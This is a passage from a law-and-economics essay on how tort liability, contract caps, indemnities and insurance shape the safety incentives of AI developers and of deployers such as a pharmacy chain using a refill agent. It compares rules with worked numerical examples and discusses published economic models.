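| Testing only | 6% | $60,000 | $15,000 | $75,000 |
| Both | 2% | $20,000 | $41,000 | $61,000 |

The best outcome is for both companies to act, at a total cost of $61,000. We assume that both can pay any damages, that courts make no mistakes, and that the companies cannot make a contract about safety because neither can verify what the other does.

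If the chain is strictly liable, as it roughly would be under the employer's rule, testing cuts its expected costs from $100,000 to $75,000, so it tests. The developer pays nothing for accidents, so it does no extra alignment work. The total cost is $75,000. If only the developer is strictly liable, it does the alignment work because that cuts its expected costs from $100,000 to $76,000. The chain then has no reason to test, and the total cost is $76,000.

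Splitting the damages equally does no better than making the chain pay them all. Once the chain tests, alignment prevents $40,000 of expected harm, but the developer would save only half of that, and it won't spend $26,000 to save $20,000. The chain still tests, because it saves $20,000 by spending $15,000. No other split leads to both investments, because the developer must bear at least 65 percent of the damages before it will invest in alignment, and the chain must bear at least 50 percent before it will test an aligned agent.

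Every split fails in the example only because the developer has one customer. If the same $26,000 of work protects two identical chains, it prevents twice as much harm. A split of 49 percent to the developer and 51 percent to each chain would then give all three companies enough reason to act. Real developers have many customers, so shared liability may work better in practice than in the example.

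Under negligent selection with no developer liability, the chain tests because it owes nothing if it is careful. The developer again does nothing, so the total is $75,000, but patients now bear $60,000 of it. The chain would test even if being careless made it liable only for the accidents that testing would have prevented, since those cost $40,000 a year.

The result improves if the developer has residual liability, meaning that it pays for the harm that remains when the chain has chosen carefully. The chain still tests. The developer now expects to pay $60,000 in damages without the alignment work, or $46,000 for the work and damages together. It therefore does the work, and the total falls to $61,000.

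Two other rules reach that minimum. If both companies are liable only for negligence, and reasonable care includes alignment work by the developer and testing by the chain, each takes its precaution to avoid liability. If the developer is liable for negligence and the chain is strictly liable for the rest, the developer does the alignment work to avoid liability, and the chain tests because testing reduces its own costs from $50,000 to $35,000.

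| Rule | Who acts | Developer's costs | Chain's costs | Patients' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain strictly liable | Chain | $0 | $75,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| Developer strictly liable | Developer | $76,000 | $0 | $0 | $76,000 |
| Equal split | Chain | $30,000 | $45,000 | $0 | $75,000 |
| Negligent selection, no developer liability | Chain | $0 | $15,000 | $60,000 | $75,000 |
| Negligent selection, developer liable for the rest | Both | $46,000 | $15,000 | $0 | $61,000 |
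| Negligence for both | Both | $26,000 | $15,000 | $20,000 | $61,000 |
| Developer negligence, chain strictly liable for the rest | Both | $26,000 | $35,000 | $0 | $61,000 |

Under each of the three best rules, at least one company can escape liability by taking care. Both companies can then face the full cost of an accident when they decide what to spend. A fixed split cannot achieve this, because any damages one company pays reduce what the other owes. The three rules differ only in whether the developer, the patients or the chain bears the remaining $20,000.

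### When the chain can verify alignment

Strict liability for the chain works much better if the chain can check that the developer has done the alignment work. A chain that tests would save $40,000 a year in expected damages by using an aligned agent, and the work costs $26,000. Any extra charge between those amounts benefits both companies. At $33,000, for example, the chain's total cost falls from $75,000 to $68,000 and the developer makes a profit of $7,000. The developer does the alignment work, the chain tests, and the total cost to society is $61,000.

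*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) proved a general version of this result for products such as lawnmowers and guns. In its model, competing manufacturers sell a product that can injure bystanders, and buyers see exactly how safe it is before they pay. If users can afford to pay for the harm they cause, making them solely liable leads to the best possible outcome. Users handle the product carefully and pay more for worthwhile safety features. They also buy the right quantity, because the price plus their expected damages reflects the product's full cost to society.

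Negligent selection alone does not create the same demand for alignment. A chain that has tested its agent owes nothing for the remaining $60,000 of expected harm, so it has no reason to pay $26,000 for a better-aligned agent that would reduce that harm. It would have a reason if the court treated buying a well-aligned agent as part of careful selection. The court could reasonably do so when alignment is verifiable, because a chain that declined the better agent would be refusing to spend $26,000 to prevent $40,000 of harm.

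How the law divides liability between companies may matter less if they can bargain over safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy 2026) models an AI provider that serves several competing businesses, which initially bear all the costs of safety failures. If a regulator shifts part of that liability to the provider, the provider charges higher fees, and safety spending and profits stay the same. In this version of the model, the provider has already made its own investment and negotiates with each business over both the fee and the business's safety spending, so the result doesn't carry over to companies that cannot see or bargain over each other's safety work.

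A pharmacy chain's own tests can reveal common errors but will usually miss rare ones. The market is therefore likely to reward developers much more for removing common errors than for removing rare ones, including rare ones that kill people.

Hay and Spier put primary liability on users because, in their model, users can observe the product but manufacturers cannot observe its use. The reverse may be true of AI agents, since a developer that hosts an agent can log what each deployer does with it, while deployers know little about how it was trained. This weakens the case for relying on deployers to pay for alignment through the market.

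### When the alignment work is hidden

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) models this harder case. An expert, such as a doctor, uses an AI system to decide whether to do something risky, such as operate. The system sometimes hallucinates. The expert can pay to check its answer, but the check catches only some hallucinations. The developer can spend money to improve accuracy, but the expert knows only how good the technology is in general. If the decision turns out badly, the expert's reputation suffers regardless of who compensates the patient.

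If the expert using a system is liable, the expert checks it whenever checking is worthwhile, but the developer invests nothing in accuracy because it cannot charge more for an improvement that customers cannot see. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, though less than would be ideal, and the expert often checks too little and takes too many risks. An expert who worries about reputation may instead avoid a useful system, expecting not to check it properly when the developer is liable.

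In this model, making the expert liable is better only if checking is valuable and the technology is moderately accurate. If the technology is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile, making the developer liable is better, because only that rule encourages further improvement. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as AI improves. They measure success by the combined profits of the expert and the developer, which match social welfare if victims receive full compensation.

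A better agent can also raise the risk of an accident by discouraging the deployer from testing it. Suppose the pharmacy chain owes no damages but expects to lose $400,000 in business after an accident, and testing costs $15,000. With the old agent, testing lowers the chance of an accident from 10 to 6 percent. That saves the chain an expected $16,000, so it tests. A better agent has an 8 percent chance of an accident without testing and 5 percent with it. Testing now saves an expected $12,000, so the chain stops, and the chance of an accident rises from 6 to 8 percent. If the chain had to pay for the harm to patients, it would keep testing.

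Better checking can weaken the developer's incentive to improve its model. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, let *q* be the chance that the risky action would cause harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *m* the chance that a check catches a hallucination. If nobody checks, each unit of extra accuracy saves a liable developer *qH*/2 in expected damages, because a hallucinating system recommends the action half the time. If the expert checks, the saving is only (1 − *m*)*qH*/2. With their illustrative figures of *q* = 0.3, *H* = 20 and *m* = 0.8, checking reduces the saving from 3 to 0.6.

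De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule close to negligent selection with residual developer liability. The developer is liable if the expert checked the AI's answer, and otherwise the expert is liable. De Chiara and colleagues favor this rule less than the pharmacy example would suggest, because it leads to too much checking. Also, if the AI becomes so accurate that experts stop checking its answers, the experts bear all the liability and the developer stops investing.

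That weakness comes from requiring a check in every case. A court applying negligence law should not find a chain careless for skipping a $15,000 test that would have prevented only $5,000 of harm. The developer would then remain liable and still have a reason to improve its model. So the deployer's defence should be that it chose reasonably, which may not always require a test.

A more serious problem is that, if nobody else can verify what a check revealed, an expert with little reputation to lose may check only to shift liability to the developer, and then follow the AI's advice even after discovering a hallucination. A pharmacy chain could similarly test its agent, learn that it misreads decimals, bury the report and deploy the agent anyway. A court would therefore need to see the test results and what the chain did about them, not just the testing company's invoice. De Chiara and colleagues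 are writing about checks on individual answers, which are closer to supervision than to selection, but a deployer testing an agent before buying it has the same temptation.

Chopard and Musy (2025) are more favourable to this combination. In *Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions*, they find that strict liability for AI producers and fault-based liability for users is socially efficient in health care, and that making the physician alone fully liable can also be efficient. The second finding fits Hay and Spier's model better than that of De Chiara and colleagues, in which a developer with no liability would do no hidden safety work.

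### Rules aimed only at deployers

A rule that regulates only deployers can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular field. The two share revenue, and each can invest in safety and performance. A regulator sets a minimum safety level for either or both.

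Suppose that without regulation the developer brings an agent to 6 on a ten-point safety scale, and the specialist raises it to 8. The developer doesn't stop at 4 because the specialist would then reach only 6, and both would lose revenue. If the regulator requires specialists to reach 7, the developer can stop at 4 and rely on the specialist to make up the difference, so the finished product scores 7 instead of 8.

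In the model, this happens only if the required minimum is no higher than the level the market would have reached on its own, and it does not happen when the regulator targets the developer alone. Suitable standards for both companies can improve safety and make both better off, because each can invest without worrying that the other will take advantage by doing less.

Laufer and colleagues model minimum standards backed by penalties, not damages after an accident, so their results apply only loosely to tort law. But a duty of careful selection has a similar weakness if developers aren't liable. A chain that meets the standard owes nothing, so it has little reason to do more. The developer, meanwhile, knows that the chain must make up for some of the agent's faults. The resemblance is weaker if courts expect deployers to reject poorly aligned agents, because a developer that cut back on alignment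 would lose customers.

In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard for downstream businesses never backfires by reducing the provider's investment, although a very strict one could make AI too expensive to adopt. Tsoy attributes the difference from Laufer and colleagues' result partly to their assumptions about costs and partly to their not modeling competition and bargaining directly. Rules for deployers could therefore backfire, but lawmakers should not assume that every one will.

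Tsoy finds that a developer may invest too little in safety, because it receives only part of the value its safety work creates for customers. Suppose alignment work costing $26,000 would save each of ten pharmacy chains $5,000, and the developer can recover half of those savings through higher fees. The developer would receive $25,000, less than the work costs, so it would not do the work even though the chains would save $50,000. The chains would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates separately. Tsoy's model covers fairly minor errors that developers can reduce with more safety data, and excludes catastrophic risks.

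When criminals cause the harm, more liability for the deployer is not always better. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that searches its software for weaknesses while an attacker searches for the same ones. Greater liability makes the bank search harder, but the attacker then hurries to strike before the bank finishes its repairs. Some of the extra spending is wasted, so it can be best for the bank to pay only part of the loss. This does not justify reducing a pharmacy chain's liability for wrong doses, because greater care by pharmacists does not make dosing errors happen sooner.

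### How much deployers use the agent

Liability for the remaining $20,000 of expected harm in the pharmacy example affects how much deployers use AI as well as who compensates the patient. Suppose the agent would let the chain open an overnight refill service worth $50,000 a year before the cost of precautions and accidents. If both companies are liable only for negligence, the chain spends $15,000 on testing and pays the developer $26,000 for alignment. It opens the service and makes $9,000. But patients bear the $20,000 of expected harm, so society loses $11,000.

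If the chain is strictly liable for the remaining harm, its costs are $61,000 and it doesn't open the service. The same is true if the developer is liable and adds the $20,000 to its price. The same effect could lead the chain to replace its pharmacists with an agent that is no safer. Economists call this an effect on activity levels rather than on care.

When the developer is liable, the effect on developers and deployers depends on how the developer charges. In Tsoy's model, a fee for each unit of text that the AI processes makes businesses use the AI less, while a flat subscription does not affect how much they produce. A developer with residual liability would therefore do more to discourage excessive use if it charged by usage. However, Tsoy also finds that developers invest more in safety under subscriptions.

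Charging every customer the same price can also drive away the careful ones. In an example from Hay and Spier, a product costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99 percent cause no harm, and 1 percent cause $300 of harm each and cannot pay for it. If manufacturers have to pay for the harm, the price must rise to $13 to cover the average. The harmless users value the product at only $12.99, so they stop buying it, and the price for the remaining users rises to $310. A developer that cannot tell careful pharmacies from careless ones could lose the careful ones in the same way. Monitoring customers or inspecting their test results would help it charge the careless ones more.

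The legal scholar Gabriel Weil prefers strict liability for frontier AI partly because, as Ramakrishnan describes his argument, negligence law cannot deal with a developer that takes every available precaution but should not have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan replies that the release itself can be careless. In 2014, for example, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said in *Lance v. Wyeth* that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows or should know is too harmful for anyone to use.

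Ramakrishnan is right about the decision to release a dangerous model, but the reply is weaker on how much people use an acceptable one. A court is unlikely to find a pharmacy chain negligent for using a good agent to process two million refills instead of one million, even if the second million was hardly worth the risk.

### What courts can judge

All three of the best rules in the pharmacy example need a court to decide whether somebody took enough care, and the court may get this wrong. Suppose the court excuses a chain that relied on a worthless certificate. Under negligent selection with residual developer liability, the chain stops testing, the developer still does the alignment work, and the total cost rises from $61,000 to $76,000. Suppose instead the court demands $30,000 of testing when anything beyond $15,000 is useless. The chain complies, because not complying would cost it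 $35,000 in testing and damages. The total is again $76,000, so either mistake eliminates the rule's advantage.

The court can also mistakenly accept a useless $5,000 review as reasonable alignment work. A developer that is liable only for negligence will then spend only the $5,000, and the total cost is $80,000 if the chain tests. A developer with residual liability would not benefit from the court's mistake, because it pays for the remaining accidents however the court judges its work.

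The best practical argument for combining negligent selection with residual developer liability is that the court has to assess only how the pharmacy chain chose its agent, which it can compare with what other pharmacies do. A rule that combines developer negligence with strict liability for the chain would instead require the court to decide whether the developer's training methods were good enough. That is probably the part of the case it understands least, and independent experts on it are scarce.

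Someone still has to establish that the agent caused the injury. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) studies AI that acts as a doctor, focusing on the records a court can use, such as logs, warnings, prescriptions and outcomes. If the records separate the AI's errors from the natural course of the illness and from the patient's failure to follow advice, liability for the AI's faults can work as it does in economic theory. If they are too coarse to separate these causes, there may be no ideal rule, because the payment that makes the developer more careful also insures patients against the consequences of their own carelessness.

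When several causes combine, Chan would base liability on how much each party's conduct affected the risk. The pharmacy example shows why this approach is more useful than naming a single cause. If neither company acts, the chance of an accident is 10 percent. Alignment alone would lower it by five percentage points, testing alone by four, and both together by eight. Many of the accidents would not have happened if either company had acted, so there is no good way to say which one caused them.

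Chan also points out that developers can design the records on which their own liability depends. For example, a refill agent might require a pharmacist to click "confirm" on uncertain refills without explaining the uncertainty. The log would then show that a person had approved each of the agent's worst mistakes. The pharmacy chain would look careless, although the developer had designed the agent so that the pharmacist could not make an informed decision.

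### Reasons not to look for problems

Many people never learn that software injured them, or can't prove it, but Hay and Spier assume that victims automatically receive compensation. If only half of the injured patients recover damages, alignment work that costs a developer with residual liability $26,000 saves it only $20,000, so the developer doesn't do the work. At least 65 percent of the injured patients must recover damages for the work to pay for itself.

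Developers have a reason to avoid finding out what is wrong with their models. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that investigates a risk creates evidence that may help victims prove that the product injured them and that the company knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. The same records can help the company show that it took care, but it cannot be sure that a jury will see them that way.

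The pharmacy example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the chain tests its agent, and the developer suspects a fault but doesn't investigate. The chance of an accident is 6 percent, and half of the injured patients can prove their case, so the developer expects to pay $30,000. If it investigates, publishes what it finds and does the alignment work, the chance of an accident falls to 2 percent, but the published evidence lets 90 percent of injured patients prove their case. The developer then expects to pay $44,000, of which $18,000 is damages and $26,000 is for the alignment work. Before counting the cost of the investigation, not investigating saves the developer $14,000 and makes society $14,000 worse off.

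A negligence rule could help. A developer that investigated and fixed the fault would owe nothing for the remaining accidents, so its cost would be $26,000 instead of $30,000. But if juries used the developer's own research to find it careless in half of the cases that patients could prove, its expected cost would rise to $35,000, and not investigating would again cost it less. This fits Ramakrishnan's view that strict liability and negligence each make the problem worse in a different respect.

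The problem is especially serious for AI because the companies that build the models have much of the relevant expertise. Makers of other dangerous products often have to test them and disclose the results to a regulator. Ramakrishnan writes that AI developers face no comparable requirements, although California and New York now require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they guard against some of the worst risks.

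Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they failed to look for or report harmful incidents, or did not hire independent investigators. In the example, doubling the damages for a developer that didn't investigate would raise its expected cost from $30,000 to $60,000, so it would do better to investigate, even under strict liability. After a catastrophe, directors and senior managers might also have to pay personally if the company had not used independent investigators.

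Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants regulators or independent experts to have the power to ensure that developers investigate their models properly before anyone is hurt. The case for this is strongest with rare, severe failures, because customers' tests will usually miss them and a developer may find it cheaper not to look.

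## What changes when contracts shift the loss or one side cannot pay?

The pharmacy example assumed that each company pays what the law requires. In practice, the developer and the pharmacy chain sign a contract before anyone is hurt, and that contract can shift most of the loss from one to the other. Either company may also have too little money to pay the patient. Both problems can undermine an otherwise good liability rule.

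### One judgment, several outcomes

Suppose a patient wins $1 million. The jury finds both companies negligent and assigns 60 percent of the responsibility to the developer and 40 percent to the chain. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from either company. A company that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other through a claim called contribution. If the chain pays her the full $1 million, it can recover $600,000 from the developer.

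English law generally makes each of two wrongdoers who cause the same injury liable for the full loss. Many American states have cut this rule back, so that some defendants owe only their own share. In Texas, a defendant usually owes the full award only if it bears more than 50 percent of the responsibility. The finding of vicarious liability in *Lipe* was therefore important, because it raised the freight broker's share from 23 to 68 percent, above that threshold.

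Now suppose the contract caps what either company owes the other at the fees the chain paid in the previous 12 months, which came to $150,000. The chain pays the patient $1 million, recovers $150,000 from the developer and bears the other $850,000, even though the jury thought the developer was more to blame.

The clause does not reduce what the patient can collect, because she never agreed to it. She can still demand the whole $1 million from the developer. But the same cap applies to the developer's claim against the chain, so the developer recovers only $150,000 of the chain's $400,000 share. The result changes again if the chain has also given the developer an uncapped indemnity.

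| Contract | Who pays the patient | Chain's final cost | Developer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clause | Either | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| Cap of $150,000 on both sides | Chain | $850,000 | $150,000 |
| Cap of $150,000 on both sides | Developer | $150,000 | $850,000 |
| Same cap, plus an uncapped indemnity from the chain | Developer | $1,000,000 | $0 |

With the cap alone, most of the loss stays with whichever company the patient collects from, which is a poor way to reward care. These figures assume that a court would apply the cap to contribution claims. The chain could argue that its right to contribution comes from the law rather than the contract, but the strength of that argument would depend on the contract's wording.

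### The developers' standard terms

Developers' contracts normally cap liability at 12 months' fees. This cap appears in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, in the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses, and in the cloud terms of Google (2026) on the UK government's procurement site. A large chain may be able to negotiate better terms, but a pharmacy that clicks "I agree" gets these. If it pays $3,000 a year for its agent, the cap is $3,000, no matter how badly the agent injures someone.

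Anthropic's cap covers damages "arising out of or related to" the terms and expressly includes negligence and strict product liability. OpenAI's covers liability "under the agreement", so a customer seeking contribution could more easily argue that its claim falls outside the cap. OpenAI also makes an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows the same exception in the text dated January 2026. A chain that could prove OpenAI knowingly sold it an agent that misread decimals might therefore avoid the cap. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, though their limits apply only as far as the law allows.

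In their standard terms, all three companies promise to defend customers against certain claims that the service infringes intellectual property, but not against claims that it injured someone.

The customers' promises are broader. OpenAI and Google require customers to indemnify them against claims related to the applications the customers build. That would probably include a refill agent that a chain built on one of their models. Anthropic requires customers to indemnify it against claims related to their inputs and data, or to uses that break its rules. Anthropic could argue that this covers a wrong-dose claim because the prescription was an input. The chain would answer that the prescription was correct and the model misread it. None of the caps applies to these indemnities.

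It is less clear that a developer could use such an indemnity to recover the cost of its own negligence. American courts often require explicit wording for this. Anthropic's terms exclude claims to the extent they arise from its fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement, but the list does not include negligence.

If courts enforced these indemnities in full, negligent selection would lose its best result in the earlier example. A developer that can recover the cost of the remaining accidents from the chain has no reason to do the alignment work, and the total cost rises from $61,000 to $75,000 unless the chain can verify alignment and pay for it. Most American states already refuse to enforce some indemnities in construction contracts. A legislature that wanted developers to keep this liability would probably need a similar rule.

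Other clauses concern how customers use the product. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make customers responsible for overseeing the company's agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. Under the same terms, OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, although the company also sells a version of ChatGPT for healthcare and tells its users to verify the output. Google forbids "High-Risk Activities", which might include dispensing medicine. Anthropic leaves customers to judge whether outputs suit their purpose and where a human should review them.

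These contract terms don't remove the patient's claim against the developer, but they could help her claim against the chain. She could show the jury that the chain agreed in writing to check the agent's work and then didn't. The developer could use the same clause to argue that it reasonably expected the chain to catch mistakes. That argument should carry little weight if the developer knew about a specific fault but disclosed only a general need for care.

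### A pharmacy with $200,000

Economists call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Bankruptcy limits what such a company can lose, which gives it less reason to be careful.

In the earlier example, an accident costs $1 million, and if the developer does no extra alignment work, testing for $15,000 a year lowers the chance of an accident from 10 to 6 percent. But if the deployer is an independent pharmacy with $200,000 in assets, it treats a $1 million accident as a $200,000 one.

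Under strict liability, the pharmacy expects to pay $20,000 a year if it doesn't test. If it tests, it expects to pay $15,000 for testing and $12,000 in damages, or $27,000 in total. So it doesn't test, even though testing would prevent $40,000 of expected harm.

Under negligence, a careful pharmacy owes nothing for the accidents that remain after testing. The pharmacy therefore tests, because testing costs it only $15,000, while it still expects to pay $20,000 if it doesn't test.

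Under strict liability, the pharmacy gains from testing only by avoiding liability for the accidents that testing prevents, while under negligence it also avoids liability for the accidents that still happen. If the pharmacy's assets are *A*, testing saves it 0.04*A* under strict liability and 0.10*A* under negligence. It will test only if its assets exceed $375,000 under strict liability, or $150,000 under negligence.

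Negligence also fails to make a pharmacy test if the pharmacy has less than $150,000, and it can fail for a richer one. If only half of injured patients can prove their case, the pharmacy with $200,000 expects to pay $10,000 for not testing, so it saves money by skipping the test. It also saves money by skipping the test if the court makes a careless pharmacy pay only for accidents that testing would have prevented. The expected cost of not testing is then $8,000, and negligence loses its advantage.

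If both companies were careless, joint and several liability protects the patient from the pharmacy's lack of money. With the 60–40 split, she would collect $200,000 from the small pharmacy and the remaining $800,000 from the developer. If each company owed only its own share, the developer would pay $600,000 and she would be $200,000 short. Joint and several liability also gives the developer a reason to ask whether its customers carry insurance, since it has to cover what they can't pay.

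### Hiring a contractor that cannot pay

The supplier may instead be the company that cannot pay. Suppose the chain buys its refill agent from a start-up with $50,000 and no insurance. The chain tests the agent properly, so it is not careless about the agent's competence. A patient wins $1 million from the start-up but collects only $50,000. Should the chain have chosen a supplier that could pay?

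The best-known case for saying yes is *Becker v. Interstate Properties* (1978), decided by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey. In 1972 a truck ran over Gary Becker, a 19-year-old who was helping to build a shopping centre, and crushed his pelvis. The driver worked for Windsor Contracting, a subcontractor of Becker's own employer. Windsor had $10,000 of liability insurance and, by its owner's estimate, a net worth of a couple of thousand dollars. There was evidence that cover of up to $250,000 was standard in the industry, and the project's architect called Windsor's $10,000 "ridiculous".

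Becker sued I.P. Construction, the general contractor, which had the right to approve every subcontractor. The trial judge dismissed the claim. The Third Circuit had to predict what New Jersey's courts would do, and relied heavily on a 1959 remark by the state's supreme court that "perhaps much can be said" for making the hirer pay when its contractor can't. Two of the three judges concluded that failing to hire a solvent or adequately insured subcontractor could breach the duty to choose a competent one.

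The court gave three reasons. I.P. could spread the loss more easily than Becker. It could have insisted on insurance, even if it couldn't control how Windsor's driver drove. And it benefited from the lower price that an underinsured subcontractor can charge. But the court said that if a jury found I.P. had acted unreasonably, the company would owe only the difference between the cover it had required and the cover it should have required, about $240,000 on these figures.

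Judge Hunter dissented. No other American court had imposed such a duty, and he thought it would keep new contractors with little capital from finding work. He also objected that the duty seemed to apply only to hirers with more than modest means, although tort duties do not normally depend on the defendant's wealth. Alaska's supreme court had earlier rejected a similar duty, partly because much of the burden would fall on ordinary wage earners who hire someone for a job.

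A New Jersey appeals court declined to follow the prediction in *Becker* when it decided *Cassano v. Aschoff* (1988), and the Third Circuit itself abandoned that prediction in *Robinson v. Jiffy Executive Limousine* (1993). The Arizona court in *Pacheco* took a similar view of missing workers' compensation insurance.

The usual objection is that a lack of money doesn't injure anyone. Section 411 would require the start-up's lack of money to have caused the wrong dose, and it did not. The *Becker* majority answered that the victim suffers a second loss, the lack of compensation, which the hirer could have prevented by asking for proof of insurance. That answer is sensible when the hirer is a business that regularly buys such services, but much weaker when the hirer is a homeowner, and the majority said its rule need not apply to homeowners.

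Choosing an uninsured AI supplier is probably not negligent in itself under most American law today. An exception may develop where a statute requires the supplier to carry insurance. In *Puckrein v. ATI Transport* (2006), New Jersey's supreme court treated the liability insurance that trucks must carry by law as part of a haulier's basic competence. AI suppliers rarely face such a requirement, and there is no settled figure comparable to the $250,000 in *Becker*. A pharmacy chain would still be wise to ask for proof of cover, because a supplier that can't pay an injured patient would also be unable to pay contribution to the chain.

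### What an insurance requirement did in Texas

The oil and gas industry provides evidence that companies take more care when they are made able to pay for damage. In 2001 Texas began to require producers to buy private insurance for damage beyond what their own assets could cover. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used administrative data to compare how small and large producers responded. If small producers had been taking risks because bankruptcy protected them, they should have changed their behavior more than large producers, which already stood to pay for the damage they caused.

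That is what happened. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, compares violations of water-protection rules in the two years before and after the requirement took effect that June. Violations fell noticeably among small producers but did not change meaningfully among large ones. Anyone attributing the drop to oil prices or stricter inspections would have to explain why only small producers responded.

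Better behaviour was part of the reason, but many small producers also cut their output, and those with the worst environmental records left the market. Boomhower found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, and that some high-cost production, which may not have been worth the damage it did, stopped.

The result supports requiring small deployers of AI agents to carry insurance. But premiums in Texas reflected each producer's ability to pay and its safety record, and a new AI supplier has hardly any safety record, so an insurer might turn away good newcomers along with bad ones. Fewer patients might then receive wrong doses, but partly because fewer small pharmacies could use an agent.

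Freight brokers could eventually provide a closer test, since their liability concerns the choice of a contractor. *Montgomery* was decided less than seven months ago, so it is too early to tell whether brokers now vet carriers more carefully. For several years before that, federal appeals courts disagreed about negligent-selection claims against brokers, so researchers could compare brokers' choices in regions that allowed the claims with those in regions that barred them. But large brokers work nationwide and may have used the same checks everywhere.

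### Cover for AI agents

The pharmacy's existing insurance may cover its agent by accident. A professional liability policy written for human pharmacists might pay for the agent's wrong dose even though the policy doesn't mention software. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that it accounts for the vast majority of AI agent risk and that insurers have not priced it. They are beginning to exclude the risk instead. Policies that expressly cover AI agents are new and inconsistent.

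Trout and colleagues have a stake in AI insurance, since the lead author works for an AI insurer and several others come from insurers, brokers and AI companies. They expect policies worth billions of dollars to be possible by 2030 if the industry cooperates. Their account of the obstacles is more useful than this forecast. More than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers, so a fault in one model could injure patients at thousands of pharmacies in the same week. Insurers can cope with many unrelated accidents much more easily than with a single fault that causes losses everywhere at once.

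For that reason, they advise insurers to exclude risks that are currently uninsurable, such as losses from failures of upstream model providers. This is prudent for the insurer, but it could leave the pharmacy with very little protection. If the model misreads a decimal point, the pharmacy's policy may exclude the loss and its contract may limit the developer's contribution to a year's fees. The patient could still collect from the developer if she proved that it was liable.

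### When insurance makes anyone safer

Insurance can also make a pharmacy less careful because somebody else now pays for its mistakes, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Those efforts can include charging careful customers less, inspecting customers, requiring safety measures, and refusing cover.

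Insurance gives the small pharmacy a financial reason to test its agent only if the insurer can tell whether it does. Suppose the pharmacy is strictly liable and the law requires it to insure against the full $1 million. An insurer that breaks even would charge $100,000 a year if the pharmacy doesn't test and $60,000 if it does. Testing costs $15,000 and lowers the premium by $40,000, so the pharmacy tests. If the insurer can't tell who tests and charges everyone $100,000, testing saves the pharmacy nothing, and the insurance compensates patients without preventing wrong doses.

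The insurer has to see the tests, because a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays itself, can't make testing worthwhile for the pharmacy on its own. For a $15,000 test, the deductible would have to exceed $375,000, which is more than the pharmacy has.

The pharmacy wouldn't buy such a policy voluntarily either, because it would cost at least $60,000 a year, while bankruptcy already limits the pharmacy's expected loss to $20,000. A mandate would solve that problem, but even with the discount the pharmacy would pay a total of $75,000 a year for testing and insurance. It might reasonably give up the agent, much as small producers in Texas cut their output.

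An insurer that covers hundreds of pharmacies could also afford to test a model thoroughly, which a single pharmacy can't, and could charge less to pharmacies that use a better-aligned one. That would give developers a reason to do alignment work that individual customers can't see.

Insurers have done this sort of work before. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Trout and colleagues also cite the Closed Claims Project, which used pooled medical malpractice records to develop safer practices and helped sharply reduce deaths. But Trout acknowledges in an earlier article that insurers have sometimes set prices too low to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. An insurer that accepted a general certificate in place of a test on refills would likewise encourage box-ticking.

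Trout sees less potential in insuring small risks and product accidents, where customers already punish bad products, than in insuring rare catastrophes. For catastrophes, Trout would require the leading developers to buy cover from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Developers could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries, since that would leave the risk inside the same company. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial reason to want its rivals to be careful, though it might also give the group a reason to keep bad news private.

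Wrong doses are the more ordinary kind of risk, which insurers would normally price from past claims. AI changes too fast for this to work well. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, and they propose setting premiums using performance tests alongside claims records. An insurer that did so would also have to require retesting after every model update as a condition of the policy.
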